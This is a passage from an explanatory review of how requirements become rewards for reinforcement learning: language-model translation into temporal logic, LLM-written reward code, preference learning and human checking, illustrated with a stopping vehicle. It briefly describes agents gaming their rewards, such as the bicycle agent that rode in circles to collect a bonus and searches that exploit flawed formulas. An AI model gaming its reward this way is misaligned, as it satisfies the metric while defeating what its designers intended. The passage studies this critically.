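| Randomly generated temporal logic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Instructions for a mobile robot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but not all the errors came from the translators. Bayat and colleagues had other language models rephrase the requirements, and people later had to correct 29% of the rephrased sentences. Newer models probably do better than the ones in these tests.

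*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) takes a more favourable view and considers current models already accurate enough to be useful in practice. But it also describes formulas that look like a correct "if this happens, do that" rule and mean something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that more than 90% of generated formulas are well formed, but found no study of open-ended tasks reporting that fewer than 10% had the wrong meaning. The gap was much larger in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where 93.7% of the formulas were well formed but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

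A wrong formula is dangerous because every later step can succeed despite the error. The survey points out that verification software may find no violation in an unsafe plan. Similarly, an agent can get a perfect robustness score on the wrong requirement.

### Asking people to check the translation

Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to turn each formula back into English and asks the user to approve it. The user therefore reads instead of writing, and people are better at reading. But participants in Siu's experiment did no better with English versions and tended to approve formulas they should have rejected. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many mistakes their users would catch.

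Judging examples may be easier. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each label removed half the candidates, 20 labels would single out one formula in a million. For the stopping vehicle, the user might see a stop after 4.8 seconds and another after 5.5 seconds.

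The published tests did not involve people, and a wrong label would eliminate the correct formula. The method uses a version of linear temporal logic, so it would need some adaptation to handle deadlines in seconds.

### Language models that write rewards

A language model can also skip the formula and write the reward function as code. In *LARG2, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 for a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a table. The prompt described the robot and the task and listed the reward function's inputs and outputs. If the code failed to run, the system sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction.

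The model wrote only the task-specific part of the reward code for nine tasks. People had already supplied the simulator and the general reward terms, including a bonus for lifting an object and a penalty for taking too many actions, so they still did most of the shaping by hand. In a related test, the model wrote code that chose target positions for objects, and 28 of 32 programs passed validation. Most of the robot's failures came from targets it couldn't reach.

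Perez and colleagues also had the model write tests for its own reward functions, but these only checked whether the reward was positive or negative when it should be. The bonus that made the bicycle agent ride in circles would pass such a test, because it was positive whenever the bicycle headed for the goal.

Eureka, another system from 2023, added agent training to the design loop. A language model receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, then proposes several reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one and scores the agents with a task metric. The model then receives the best reward function and a record of how the values of its terms changed during training, and proposes new versions. This automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed among human designers.

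People still have to supply the simulator and the task metric. For the stopping vehicle, the metric could be the share of runs that satisfy the STL formula. Such a search might then find good penalty weights without anyone having to understand why they work. But it could just as easily find weights that suit only one algorithm, and it would exploit any mistake in the formula.

Müller and Kudenko's image-comparison method divides the work more cautiously, because people write the base reward and the model supplies only a potential.

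### Learning the reward from choices and demonstrations

People who can't write a reward may still be able to say which of two runs is better. A common way to learn from such choices is to assume that the probability of preferring run A to run B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score the system is trying to learn. A difference of 2 points means that people would choose the better run about 88% of the time. Fang and colleagues trained the four parts of their translator's reward this way, although they generated the choices from calculated scores instead of asking people.

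Asking people to compare stops works well for comfort, which passengers can judge much more easily than they can define. It works less well for deadlines. If people compare stops that take 4, 4.5, 6 and 7 seconds and always prefer those under 5, their choices fit any deadline between 4.5 and 6 seconds. Only comparisons close to the limit would identify the deadline, and few people can tell 4.9 seconds from 5.1 by watching. Someone who already knows the deadline is 5 seconds would do better to specify it directly.

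Demonstrations have a similar problem. A driver who always brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 4 seconds. An agent that sees only these stops can't tell whether the driver was following a 5-second deadline, a 4-second deadline or a preferred braking rate. The difference matters at 15 m/s, where the same braking takes 6 seconds and would miss either deadline. Good drivers also rarely miss deadlines, so the agent sees few examples of failure.

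Both methods let people contribute without knowing reinforcement learning, but someone still has to choose which runs to show. A learned reward that depends only on distance and speed also can't represent a deadline any better than a handwritten reward with the same inputs.

### Does the expertise disappear or move?

The best evidence that formal methods save work comes from Bayat and colleagues' robot. The software found a controller for 97% of the instructions that it could handle and that the language model had translated correctly, and every controller met its formula. Nobody had to design a reward, but the software didn't use reinforcement learning. It calculated each controller from a simplified model of the robot, which someone had to build first.

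A formula is also easier to reuse than a tuned reward. If a team changes its learning algorithm, the 5-second deadline stays the same, but the old penalty weights may no longer work. A team that trains on a handwritten reward can still use the formula as its task metric, which avoids judging policies by the reward they were trained on.

The argument that formal specifications and language models change which expertise is needed, rather than reduce the need for it, is strongest for checking specifications. The dressing project needed a FRET expert as well as a dressing expert, and the people in Siu's study who knew formal methods were overconfident. Language models reduce the need to know the notation, but their formulas look right often enough that mistakes are hard to spot. A team may now need someone who can tell what a formula leaves out, instead of someone who can predict how an agent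 will respond to a penalty.

On balance, the new division of labour seems better, because the people who know the system can take part in more of the decisions. Checking can also be partly automated. A computer can score any recorded run against a formula, so an engineer can collect runs with known verdicts and check whether the formula gives the same verdicts. A run in which the signal appears after 20 seconds and the vehicle ignores it would reveal the missing "always", but a run that begins with the signal would not. Choosing good test runs takes experience with how systems fail, and Siu and colleagues suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance may be more useful for this than training in logic.
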